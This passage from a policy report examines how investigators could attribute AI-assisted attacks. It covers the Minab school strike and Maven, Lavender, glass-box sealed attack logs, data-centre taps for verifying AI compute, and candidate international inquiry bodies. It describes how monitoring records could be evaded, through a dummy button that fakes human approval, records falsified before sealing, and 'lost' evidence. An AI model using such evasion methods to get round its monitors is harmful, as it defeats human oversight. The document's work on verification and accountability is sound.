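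A later Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised by The Decoder, supports the part about human error. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. It remains unclear whether Centcom used the military's optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

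In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings of the main investigation the same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

On 19 September, Bloomberg published what officials had told it about the unreleased review. They said the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. According to a summary by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

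If both statements are true, people skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, though its maker had never promised that it would. This would also reconcile Bloomberg's account with most of Semafor's, since humans would have made the original mistake and then missed it partly because they trusted the software too much. Just Security had raised a similar possibility months earlier, writing that AI might have "laundered" an old label into the strike plan by making it look more reliable than it was.

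Some retellings went further than the reported findings. The headline of *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) turns one cause among several into the only one, although the article lists the others. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg a claim that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Recommending a target and failing to question one are different acts, and they would leave different records:

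| What Maven may have done | Who has suggested it | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing important, because people had listed the site and missed the school | Semafor's sources, March | The history of changes to the target's entry, and the reviewers' notes |
| Carried an old label forward without a warning | Just Security, as a possibility; officials cited by Bloomberg, September | A copy of what staff saw, with the manual and training that told them what Maven would check |
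| Recommended the site | Bloomberg, according to EconoTimes, October | The stored recommendation, with its time, its ranking and the data behind it |

No published account alleges that Maven launched the attack without human approval. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is very likely, but he was stating a belief, and human approval would be consistent with every row of the table.

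The anonymous sources also had their own interests. Officials who blame reliance on AI draw attention away from the commanders who approved the target, and people who work with targeting software have a reason to blame the old database. Some of Bloomberg's sources took part in the internal review, so Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than Semafor's general description of procedure. But outsiders cannot check that account against the logs.

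The review might help if the Pentagon published it. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) says Bloomberg reported in mid-October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November, when Newsweek published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

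### What outsiders could and could not establish

| What outsiders could establish | What rested on insiders or closed records |
|---|---|
| Tomahawks hit the school, which pointed to the United States | Who approved the target, and on what information |
| Two munitions hit the building directly, a short time apart | Whether anyone looked at the result of the first before the second arrived |
| The building had visibly been a school for years | Who in the US military knew, and why the analyst's note went nowhere |
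| The US military used Maven in the campaign | Whether Maven recommended this site, and what it displayed |
| The school was in an area with real military targets | Whether a report about a commander prompted the strike |

The evidence on the left consists of munitions, damage, images and witnesses, all familiar to chemical weapons investigators. It was enough to identify the attacker much faster than in most of the Syrian cases, because only one party to the war was known to have the missile. Nearly all the evidence about AI is on the right, and better forensic work at the school would not have moved it to the left.

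This makes a strike planned with decision-support software harder to investigate than an attack by an autonomous drone. A drone that crashes may leave its targeting software in the victims' country. Maven ran on American-controlled computers, and the missile didn't need to carry the software, only its output.

Satellite images can help outsiders work out when the strike happened, but they cannot show how the target was approved. The UN mission put the strike between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning, and Just Security put it between about 10.00 and 10.45. Amnesty's researchers had a satellite image from 10.23 in which the attack had apparently not yet begun, so the estimates fit together best if the first missile arrived between 10.30 and 10.45.

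Insiders can fill some of this gap, as the Israeli system Lavender suggests. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. The officers described Lavender as an AI system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

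The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. A few days later, The Guardian reported on a recorded talk from 2023 in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. The recording weakens the denial, but it could not show how anyone approved a particular target in Gaza.

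The Lavender testimony is more direct than anything public about Minab, because the witnesses, who were Israeli officers, described their own work. Several agreed on how the system operated and how little checking they did. Journalists covering Minab have mostly relayed what officials say investigators found. But the Israeli officers were anonymous, and neither they nor the army published the logs that could have shown whether a 20-second check was typical. An international inquiry would need to interview such witnesses under protection and check their accounts against the times recorded in the system's logs.

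### Use and reliance

There is a good argument that "was AI used?" is the wrong question to ask about Minab. The answer is almost certainly yes, in the sense that Maven was part of the campaign. But that explains very little, because the answer would be the same for an officer who read a language model's summary and then studied the target for an hour as for one who approved a list without opening it.

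Two specialists whom O'Connor interviewed make versions of this argument. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says officers have so little time to review what they receive that meaningful human control is increasingly hard to ensure. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

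The argument is right about blame and safety, but it is less helpful to an investigator because reliance is much harder to prove than use. A contract or a log can show that Centcom ran Maven. Reliance is partly a state of mind, and at Minab it apparently consisted of something people did not do. A log of an officer's actions has no entry for a check the officer never thought to make.

The speed of the US attack is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reviewing the school. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. But many people can work at once, and if Semafor's sources are right, some of the targets had been on file for years. Investigators would need to know when a reviewer opened that target's file, which images the reviewer looked at, and when the approval came.

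Approval rates can mislead in a similar way. Suppose officers accept 98 of every 100 targets that a program proposes. The proposals may be good, or the officers may be approving whatever appears on the screen. An army could find out by planting known mistakes in its exercises, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks. The high approval rate would be worrying if the officers caught only two of 20 mistakes, but not if they caught 19. The OPCW tests its laboratories similarly, by hiding control samples among real ones. Officers may be more careful in an exercise than on the first night of a war, so a good result would prove less than a bad one.

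In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members remembered the aircraft descending towards them as if to attack, but data recorded by the ship's combat system showed it climbing. The navy's investigators could therefore separate what the system had registered from what people under stress believed. This required the recorded data, the crew's testimony and a government willing to compare them. The Pentagon has interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike and presumably has whatever data Maven stored, but outsiders have neither the interviews nor the data.

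Asking only about reliance would also be a mistake. If a treaty banned a specific use, such as letting software nominate people for attack, investigators would first have to establish whether the software had done so. Otherwise, an army could answer every accusation by pointing to the human who gave the final approval, as the Israeli military in effect did when it called its systems tools for analysts. Investigators also need to know which program an army used before they can tell which logs to request or whom to interview.

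The best approach may be to replace the word "reliance" with duties that leave a record. For example, a rule could require a named person to compare every fixed target with a recent image before approving it. Compliance would be easier to check than under a rule that humans must exercise "meaningful control", which invites argument about what somebody was thinking. Someone could still open the image without really looking at it, or record a check they never made. But investigators of a strike like Minab could begin by requesting the entry that records who looked at a recent image of the building, and when.

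## Could records sealed at the time of use settle a later dispute?

An entry showing who checked a recent picture of the school in Minab would help investigators only if nobody could have written it after the attack. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a paper by two physicists for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a way to provide this assurance for records of drone strikes. Armies would record every attack by a remotely operated weapon and seal the record within moments. The army would keep the record, and an international body would hold only the seal. Altmann restated the scheme in April 2024, with some additions.

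### Recording attacks instead of inspecting software

Gubrud and Altmann argue that inspecting a drone's software cannot rule out an autonomous mode, because the owner could install one as soon as the inspectors left. They therefore want the army to show, after an attack, that a person ordered it.

In *AI Verification*, a report for a research centre at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt (2021) is more hopeful about inspection. Inspectors would look only at the part of the drone that releases the weapon, and trace where commands to that part can come from. If they can come only from a source under human control, the rest of the software can stay secret. The inspectors would also keep a hash of the code they approved, so they could detect changes on a later visit.

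That partly answers the objection about later changes. But something on the drone has to supply the code for the new hash, and a drone could be built to run one program while supplying the code for another. Mittelsteadt also accepts that armies would probably have to redesign their weapons, because the parts are too closely connected to inspect separately. An army that updates its drones every few weeks would need a new inspection each time. Keeping records of attacks avoids these difficulties, because the army has to account for what happened in an attack rather than for every program the drone could have run.

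### How the glass box works

The seal on each record would be a hash. In Mittelsteadt's example, a standard program turns the Book of Genesis, almost 40,000 words, into a code of 64 characters. Changing a single comma would produce a completely different code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the text, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible.

Under the scheme, the operator's console would store the pictures and data shown on its screen, the operator's commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It would also store codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. Each might carry their code on a physical key, and the weapon would not work without the keys. The record would begin just before the operator selects the target and end with the order to attack or, in Altmann's version, shortly afterwards.

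A separate device on the console, the glass box, would compute a hash of this record and note the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and the time together a "use of force identifier". The device is called a glass box, a play on "black box", because its hardware and software would be public, so that everyone could check what it does.

The weapon would also carry a glass box, which would detect when a missile was launched or a gun fired, note the time, and hash the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console's glass box would send its identifier over the radio link to the weapon's glass box. The stored identifier would be evidence that the weapon and the console had been in contact.

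Inspectors from the treaty body would visit periodically to download the identifiers and check that the boxes still worked. Altmann adds that armies could put the identifiers on a national server, from which the treaty body could fetch them more often. Frequent collection matters because the army can destroy the only copy of an identifier before it leaves the country. Once the treaty body has the identifier, the army can't change the record unnoticed, even if it takes months to admit inspectors.

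If someone later disputes an attack, the treaty body asks for the full record, computes its hash and compares the result with the hash it has stored. Altmann expects this to happen months after the attack, though probably not much more than a year, when the record no longer helps an enemy.

The times stored in the treaty body's database would show a thief when and how often each console had been used to attack. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a thief would find only gibberish there, but that is true only of the hashes. The glass box could instead include the time in the hashed record and send only the hash. The treaty body would then learn the time only if it requested the record.

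### One attack, three outcomes

Suppose that a reusable drone drops a grenade on a lorry at dawn. At 06:14:20 the software outlines the lorry on the operator's screen. The operator selects it at 06:14:31 and orders the attack at 06:14:36, and the console's glass box seals the record. The drone releases the grenade at 06:14:38, and its own glass box notes the time. A second later, the console's identifier reaches the drone. The table compares this attack with two variations:

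| What happened | Time of the sealed order | Time of release | Does the hash match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered the attack | 06:14:36 | 06:14:38 | Yes | Passes |
| Somebody gave the order after the grenade had fallen | 06:14:45 | 06:14:38 | Yes | Fails, because the order came too late to cause the release |
| Somebody later cut a passing school bus out of the video | 06:14:36 | 06:14:38 | No | Fails, because the record has changed |

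In the third case, the treaty body would know that the file had changed, but not what was missing, or whether someone had edited it deliberately or a disk fault had damaged it.

The comparison of times also depends on how closely the clocks agree. If the drone's clock were three seconds slow, the drone in the honest attack would appear to have released the grenade at 06:14:35, a second before the order. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023), a design for tamper-evident logs, assumes that the clocks of different devices agree only to within a few seconds. A treaty could avoid the problem by having the console send its identifier with the order instead of after the attack. The drone's glass box could then use the same clock to time both the order's arrival and the grenade's release.

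### How many records to check

Altmann would let the treaty body investigate attacks chosen at random as well as those that look suspicious. Suppose that 5 per cent of an army's records contain a defect that an examiner can see, such as an order that came after the shot. If the body checks 60 records drawn at random, the chance that none has such a defect is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. It therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

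The size of the whole collection hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Ukraine's forces made about 200,000 verified drone strikes in June 2026, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). Sixty records would be enough for a month like that too, if one in 20 were defective. Rarer defects require many more checks:

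| Share of records with a visible defect | Records to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Random checks can therefore reveal repeated violations but will probably miss a single one. If an army made one forbidden attack among 200,000, a random sample of 60 would have about one chance in 3,300 of including it. Investigators therefore need somebody to make a complaint if they are to examine a single attack like the one on the market.

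The calculation also assumes that examiners recognise every defect. If they notice only half, the chance of finding a defect in a sample of 60 records falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Honest armies will have defective records too, because cameras fail and radio links drop. If accidents spoil 1 per cent of an honest army's records, a sample of 60 has a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one defective record. The treaty body therefore could not treat every defect as a breach, and would have to request more records to see whether the defects followed a pattern.

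Storing the seals would be easy even on this scale, since two hashes for each of the June strikes would take up about 13 megabytes, roughly as much as a few phone photographs. Altmann argues that armies already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, and Ukraine’s practice supports his point. Its defence minister said that video had documented 819,737 strikes in 2025 (Petriv, 2026, *Ukraine’s Drone Army Hit 820,000 Russian Targets in 2025, Defense Minister Says*). The army confirms kills by video in DELTA, its central battlefield system (Digital State UA, *Drone Bonus Program*). Units earn points to spend on new drones, but only for hits confirmed by at least two videos (NDTV, *'Destroy More, Get More'*).

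These videos would be a poor substitute for sealed records, though. Units have an incentive to submit videos of their successes, but not of a strike that hit the wrong house. A video that proves a hit also may not show who or what chose the target. A treaty would need records of all attacks, including mistaken ones.

### How an army might cheat

An army could keep a second stock of drones without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, and Altmann would add visits to bases, observers at manoeuvres, and an exchange of each type's photographs and dimensions. The 2013 paper also argues that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. That is plausible for large aircraft but much less so for a cheap drone that carries a small computer and fits in a van.

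The duty to register would still make wreckage easier to interpret. Investigators could look for a registered glass box instead of working out from chips and antennas whether the drone had picked its own target. If the drone had never had one, its owner had broken the treaty, whether or not a pilot was flying it. But investigators would still need to establish who owned the drone.

An army could also say that enemy shelling had destroyed the console and all its records, which would sometimes be true. Altmann lists cheating and countermeasures among the subjects that need systematic study, and neither paper sets out what should follow when a record is missing. As a precaution, each seal could include the hash of the one before it. Koisser and Sadeghi link records this way, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Without some penalty, a guilty army would always do best to lose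 the evidence, so a treaty could also make failure to produce a record a breach in itself, though a lesser one than an autonomous attack.

Weapons that explode on their target are a bigger problem, because the glass box on board is destroyed too. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the console just before the attack, and that the console compute and store both hashes. This loses much of the benefit of having two boxes, because a forger no longer has to make the records on two separate devices match. All the records are in one place under the army's control. A jammer could also cut the radio link before the drone had sent its data, so even honest armies would have gaps in their records. Altmann acknowledges that rules for these weapons still have to be devised. Such rules matter a great deal, since the drones in both the Zaporizhzhia attack and the market example explode on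 their target.

Even if the boxes all work perfectly, the operator might approve whatever the software proposes. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose duties for commanders and operators that the record can help to check. The commander must have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", and must otherwise hold fire. The operator may have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to start the attack, and must refuse to use a weapon that does not give proper control. An investigator could then see what was on the screen and how many seconds passed between the software's proposal and the approval.

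The commander's duty is too strict as written, because it also rules out reliance on the "preprocessing of raw data", which almost every digital camera does before anyone sees the picture. Governments would probably negotiate a weaker rule and then argue about how much machine help to allow. The recording also starts too late for some cases. At Minab, the decision that mattered may have been a target-list entry made years before the strike. To cover that, the army would also have to seal every change to the target's file.

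### A sealed record can still be false

Like any other hash, the seal cannot show that the record was true when it was sealed. *SecLaaS* (2013), a design for preserving the logs of cloud computing companies as evidence, notes that a dishonest company could remove important entries, plant false ones or change their order. If the company does this before computing the seal, the seal will protect the false version.

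An army could similarly let a drone choose its own target while a soldier at the console presses a button that has no effect on that choice. The video of the soldier's hands and the radio link would both be genuine. The drone's software would only have to wait for the button press before firing. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they claim only that their evidence would be hard to forge.

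Sealing does make lying riskier, because the army has to commit to a version of events before it knows what evidence other people have. In the market example, the sealed video would have to show the stalls and vehicles as they were at that moment, and the army could not know that a shopkeeper had filmed the same lorry from the other side. Without sealing, the army could wait for the shopkeeper's video to appear and then edit its own to match. But sealing would not reveal the button with no effect, since the pictures from the drone would be real. To discover that, investigators would need a witness from the unit or one of its drones to test.

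### What anyone has built

No one has publicly reported a trial of a glass box on a weapon. Gubrud and Altmann called their proposal a conceptual sketch. In 2024 Altmann still listed the boxes, the hashing programs and the connection to the treaty body among the things that needed to be developed and tested, at first in simulations. Tests with real hardware would need governments to cooperate, and he suggests modelling this cooperation on joint projects on verifying nuclear disarmament.

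The nearest thing to a prototype is a civilian logging system that Koisser and Sadeghi, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, built for equipment such as smart locks and factory machines. Each device sends the hash and time of every event to a trusted "log notary", which could be the manufacturer or a regulator. Every hour, the notary combines the hashes into a single code. It also keeps enough extra data to narrow down any later tampering to a fraction of a second. When two devices interact, each can obtain a receipt proving that the other logged the event.

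The system is designed to work over unreliable connections, which would suit a battlefield. It needed only about 8 kilobytes of storage per device per hour, and one server could process around 700,000 log entries a second. These figures support Altmann's view that the computing is not a great obstacle. But the designers wanted to catch an intruder or employee who tampers with the logs of a device that had been recording accurately. A state that meant to cheat on a treaty would control its devices from the day it bought them, and could feed them false events.

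### Sealed logs in data centres

Surveillance and cyberattacks may involve only a model running in a data centre, with no weapon. For these cases, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a similar division. Devices called taps, fixed to the network cables, would record what goes into and out of the AI servers. The operator would keep the data, and the foreign government checking compliance would receive signed hashes.

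Later, the foreign government would pick some of the hashes at random. The operator would have to load the matching data into a group of computers with no outside connection, which would rerun the work to check whether the declared model produced the recorded output. The computers would release only an answer in a form both sides had agreed on beforehand, for example whether a request broke the rules. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because each would supply some of the computers, which would compare their results.

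A data centre can repeat a calculation to check whether its record is accurate, whereas an army cannot repeat an attack. The results may differ slightly because different chips round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing commercial AI, therefore requires the stored data to match exactly but allows a small numerical difference when the work runs again. The tolerance has to be narrow, or someone could pass off a falsified result as a rounding difference.

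The proposal could apply to a use ban, since Cankaya's examples of possible rules include a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Cankaya considers forbidden work by a permitted model the hardest violation to catch. Rerunning the work can show what somebody asked and what the model answered, but the text may not reveal the purpose. A request to translate a message looks the same whether it comes from a diplomat or a propaganda office. The method would work better for requests that reveal their purpose, such as the instruction to remove the warrant check from the surveillance system in Mali.

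Cankaya expects random checks to deter governments from cheating, because they would have to escape detection every time. Cankaya also notes that a hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip. If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if operators could blame every mismatch on a fault, nobody would fear the checks. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

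Taps also cover only the data centres where they are installed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is limited to large-scale AI and notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Taps would not capture the use of recognition software running on a drone or a model running on an officer's laptop.

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre and remove signals hidden in the traffic. It estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), taps that can keep up with the full speed of the network between AI servers are still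 an open problem, and mathematical proofs of every step, an alternative to rerunning samples, are expensive.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a simpler check that compares the work an operator declares with the electric current its chips draw. The test data include cases where someone trained a model while claiming only to serve users. Such a check might reveal secret training, but not what users had asked a model to do.

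Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a progress report by the engineering firm Amodo. Amodo reports good progress on the algorithms, but rates the security of the computers that rerun the work, the safe installation of taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". At the time of the report, nobody had started trying to break the system.

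### Audits that keep secrets

According to an article in Lawfare, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already tested part of this idea. They showed that several organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on private data that they did not want to reveal to one another. An army and investigators could use the same method to search a set of logs for one attack and release only the result. Both sides could read the search program beforehand and see exactly what it would disclose, whereas under managed access the host decides what to cover up. The army would still supply the logs, so the investigators would need hashes recorded earlier to check that nobody had removed anything.

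An AI company could also insist on audits when it sells to a government. In 2026 a former Google DeepMind researcher published a draft framework for such contracts. It would bar the company's AI from helping to select and attack targets unless an identifiable person made an independent judgement about each attack. It would also forbid using bulk data to profile people not already under individual investigation. An auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance with the rule on attacks.

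The framework tries to deal with secrecy by controlling where the AI runs. Any work that might involve targeting or profiling would have to stay on systems that the company could monitor and cut off within 72 hours. The company would not supply AI for such work to isolated government networks. Two or three members of the company's seven-member review board would have security clearance. They would examine the secret details and give the other members an unclassified summary. The government could keep those details secret, but not the existence of a contract, its general purpose or the agency involved.

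The framework's main attraction for a later inquiry is that a government would no longer hold the only records of what it had done with the AI. But the board could only advise, and the company's leaders could overrule it, though its annual report would tell the company's AI staff how often they had done so. The board's findings would also be under lawyer–client confidentiality, which only the company could waive, so an inquiry might never see them. The author also expected the Pentagon to resist any such terms. A company that did adopt the framework could make its monitoring records more useful as evidence by regularly giving the neutral auditor their hashes.

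### What an innocent state gains

Gubrud and Altmann write that such a scheme would let states refute false accusations, which is part of why states would join. Suppose the neighbour's pilots attacked a military command post on the morning of the market attack, and the town's government claims that the drones at the command post chose their own targets. The neighbour could release the sealed record of the command post attack and keep the rest of its operations secret. Without a seal, its critics could say it had made the video for the inquiry.

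A state could do this without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. A government that expects accusations could start sealing records on its own, much as Ukraine sealed grenades and filmed their collection when preparing its evidence for the OPCW.

A state would find it harder to prove that it made no attack at all. The neighbour could show that none of its registered drones had fired that morning, but its accuser would reply that it must have used unregistered ones. Peace researchers have suggested a comparable defence against false accusations of cyberattacks. Military and intelligence agencies would keep tamper-proof logs of their networks' external connections, recording the time, destination and amount of data, but not the content. An accused state could then show that its agencies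 had not contacted the server used in the attack. The logs would not cover hackers working for the state from a private flat.

If pilots deliberately flew the drones into the market, the record that cleared the army of using autonomous weapons would also show a soldier choosing to kill shoppers. The neighbour's government would probably prefer to say that the record was lost. Altmann expects states to hand over their records because they want to demonstrate compliance, but this government would not. The treaty would need to make handing over the record compulsory and penalise failure to do so heavily enough that losing it was not the easier choice.

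## Who could run such investigations, and would states accept them?

The seals on an army's records are of little use unless somebody has the authority to demand the records. States could give that authority to the UN Secretary-General, the Human Rights Council, the Security Council or a new treaty organisation, and private experts could do part of the work without any government's permission. The choice matters mostly because it determines who can stop an inquiry before it starts.

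### Five possible bodies

| Body | Who can start an inquiry | Who can block it | Access to the accused state | Expertise | Can it name those responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Secretary-General's mechanism for AI, created by the General Assembly | Any UN member, if the Assembly copied the 1987 rules | The Secretary-General, if the evidence is too weak | Only if the state agrees | Experts on call, nominated by governments | If its mandate allows |
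| Human Rights Council mission | A majority of the members voting | The same majority | Only if the state agrees | Mostly lawyers and human rights investigators | Yes |
| Security Council panel | Nine of the 15 members, without a veto | Any permanent member, or any seven members | The Council can order it | Specialists hired for each panel | If the Council asks |
| Treaty organisation like the OPCW | Any member state | Three quarters of its executive council, if the treaty copied the CWC | A legal right, but only in member states | Permanent staff and laboratories | If its members agree |
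| Independent attribution body | The victim | The body itself, by declining the case | None | Companies and universities | Yes |

The Security Council is the only one of the five bodies that could order a state to admit inspectors when that state has joined no treaty on the subject. In practice, it would do so only against a country without an ally among its five permanent members. If the country accused of the market attack had such an ally, that ally could veto a panel, as Russia did when it ended the JIM. In March 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of a panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009. *Tools for Compliance and Enforcement from Beyond WMD Regimes* (Revill, Katz and colleagues, 2021) describes such panels as the "eyes and ears on the ground" of sanctions committees.

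A treaty organisation would have the best staff and the clearest rule to apply, the treaty's own ban. It is also the only one of the five that would need a new treaty before it could begin. The CCW's expert group will not recommend whether to adopt a binding text until 2028, and a state that expects accusations could decline to join.

The Human Rights Council has 47 elected members, and none of them has a veto. It could already send a mission, which would apply human rights law and, in a war, the laws of war. That makes it the natural choice for investigating mass surveillance, since a 1966 covenant protects privacy, though China has signed that covenant without ratifying it. Even without a veto, China avoided a Council debate in October 2022, when members voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a report on Xinjiang by the UN's own human rights office.

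The most promising route without a treaty is probably the General Assembly, because it has set up investigations before. Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024), in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, trace how it built the Secretary-General's Mechanism in steps. In 1980 it voted 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to investigate the yellow rain allegations. In 1982 it voted 86 to 19, with 33 abstentions, to have the Secretary-General investigate future reports and keep lists of experts. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against both resolutions. In 1987 the Assembly made the arrangement permanent without a vote. In December 2016 it also created the UN body that prepares criminal cases on Syria, by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions, although Russia objected.

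In October, 163 states voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons, so a majority for an AI mechanism seems possible. But a government risks little by voting for talks, and might hesitate to support a resolution that could send investigators to its own airbases.

The new mechanism would also lack a rule whose violation it could investigate. The 1987 resolution refers to possible violations of the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against chemical and biological warfare, and AI has no equivalent treaty. The Assembly could avoid this problem by asking investigators only to establish facts. A team could determine whether the weapon that struck the market fitted the definition the CCW's expert group adopted in September, and leave others to decide whether the attack broke the laws of war. The OPCW Fact-Finding Mission in Syria began with a similarly modest mandate.

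Finding experts might be harder than winning votes. In November 2024 the existing Mechanism had 638 field experts and 92 laboratories on its lists. According to Jakob and colleagues, Western Europe and its associated countries had nominated 47 of those laboratories, and Latin America and the Caribbean only one. A list of AI specialists would probably be even more lopsided, because so many work in the United States and China. Inquiries into those two countries' conduct are also the most likely to divide opinion.

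The Mechanism can also help the accused. In 1992 Armenia asked for an investigation after Azerbaijan accused it of using chemical weapons, and the UN team found no evidence of their use.

None of the four intergovernmental bodies would take a request from an ordinary person. This is a serious gap for surveillance, where the suspect is usually the victims' own government. States do sometimes accept such requests, as they have under the Aarhus Convention, a 47-party treaty on environmental information and participation. Members of the public had brought 183 cases to its compliance committee by the time Revill and colleagues described it. The committee has nine experts who do not represent their governments, and it rejects complaints that are anonymous or manifestly unreasonable. Revill and colleagues think a similar channel for weapons treaties would be highly contentious. A channel for a surveillance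 ban would be less contentious, but the governments most likely to break the ban would be the least likely to join.

### What happened to the proposals for cyberattacks

Several organisations have proposed international bodies to investigate cyberattacks. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, suggested a council of states to investigate attacks and help settle the resulting disputes. In 2016 Microsoft proposed a body of government and private experts. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a Microsoft-funded report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed leaving governments out altogether.

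The proposed consortium would have 20 to 40 members from technology companies, universities and research institutes. Only the victim of an attack could ask for help, since the investigators would need access to the victim's computers. The consortium would choose its own cases, and a minority of its members might be enough to accept one, just as four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can agree to hear a case. Each investigation team would usually have fewer than ten people. The parties concerned could respond before the report was published. In the report, the consortium would state how confident it was in its findings and include any minority opinion.

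Davis and colleagues exclude governments from the consortium because governments often rely on evidence they cannot publish and would steer it away from their own hacking. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that, without governments, the consortium would fail in cases that only secret intelligence can solve. It would also have no power to punish anyone.

No international body exists to attribute hostile cyber operations. For *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, Shany and Schmitt (2020) held workshops with officials, lawyers and technical experts to find out whether states wanted one. The states with the strongest cyber forces showed little interest. They can trace attacks themselves, and some prefer the law to stay vague because clear rules would restrict their own operations more than their enemies'. Countries with fewer resources were more receptive. Some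 participants distrusted Microsoft's motives, and governments saw no reason to support a private consortium they could not influence when they could hire a security company. The closest existing organization is the CyberPeace Institute, which Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation set up in 2019, and which mainly publishes information that helps others identify attackers.

Official reactions have been just as mixed. UNIDIR's *Non Escalatory Attribution International Cyber Incidents* (2023), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that Japan had reservations about a new mechanism, while Pakistan wanted a common approach under the UN. It also predicts that states will hesitate to let fact-finders into their networks.

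Perhaps no central body is necessary. Eichensehr's *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* defends the current untidy system, in which many companies and governments make accusations and check one another's. In June 2016, the security company CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in the United States. Other companies soon agreed, but the US government did not officially do so until October. A single international body might have been slower, and sceptics would have had only one institution's finding to assess.

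The agreement between the companies is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because CrowdStrike had shared its data with other firms. More importantly, this kind of checking would work badly for AI, because only the company that runs a model has its logs, whereas dozens of security companies can analyze the same malicious code. A consortium would face the same problem within its membership, since the obvious members would be the companies that hold the evidence. It would need a rule that nobody judges a case involving their own employer's model or customer.

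Governments now discuss cyber security in a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as "State-led". Its first substantive meeting, in July 2026, covered threats, voluntary norms, international law, confidence-building and help for less-equipped countries, according to the meeting summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. An investigator of an AI-run attack on a power grid would still struggle to find an agreed rule to apply. Only 37 states have published their view of how international law applies in cyberspace, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*. All UN members accepted a set of norms in 2021, but CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* argues that experience has shown that agreement alone is not enough.

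### How much oversight states have accepted

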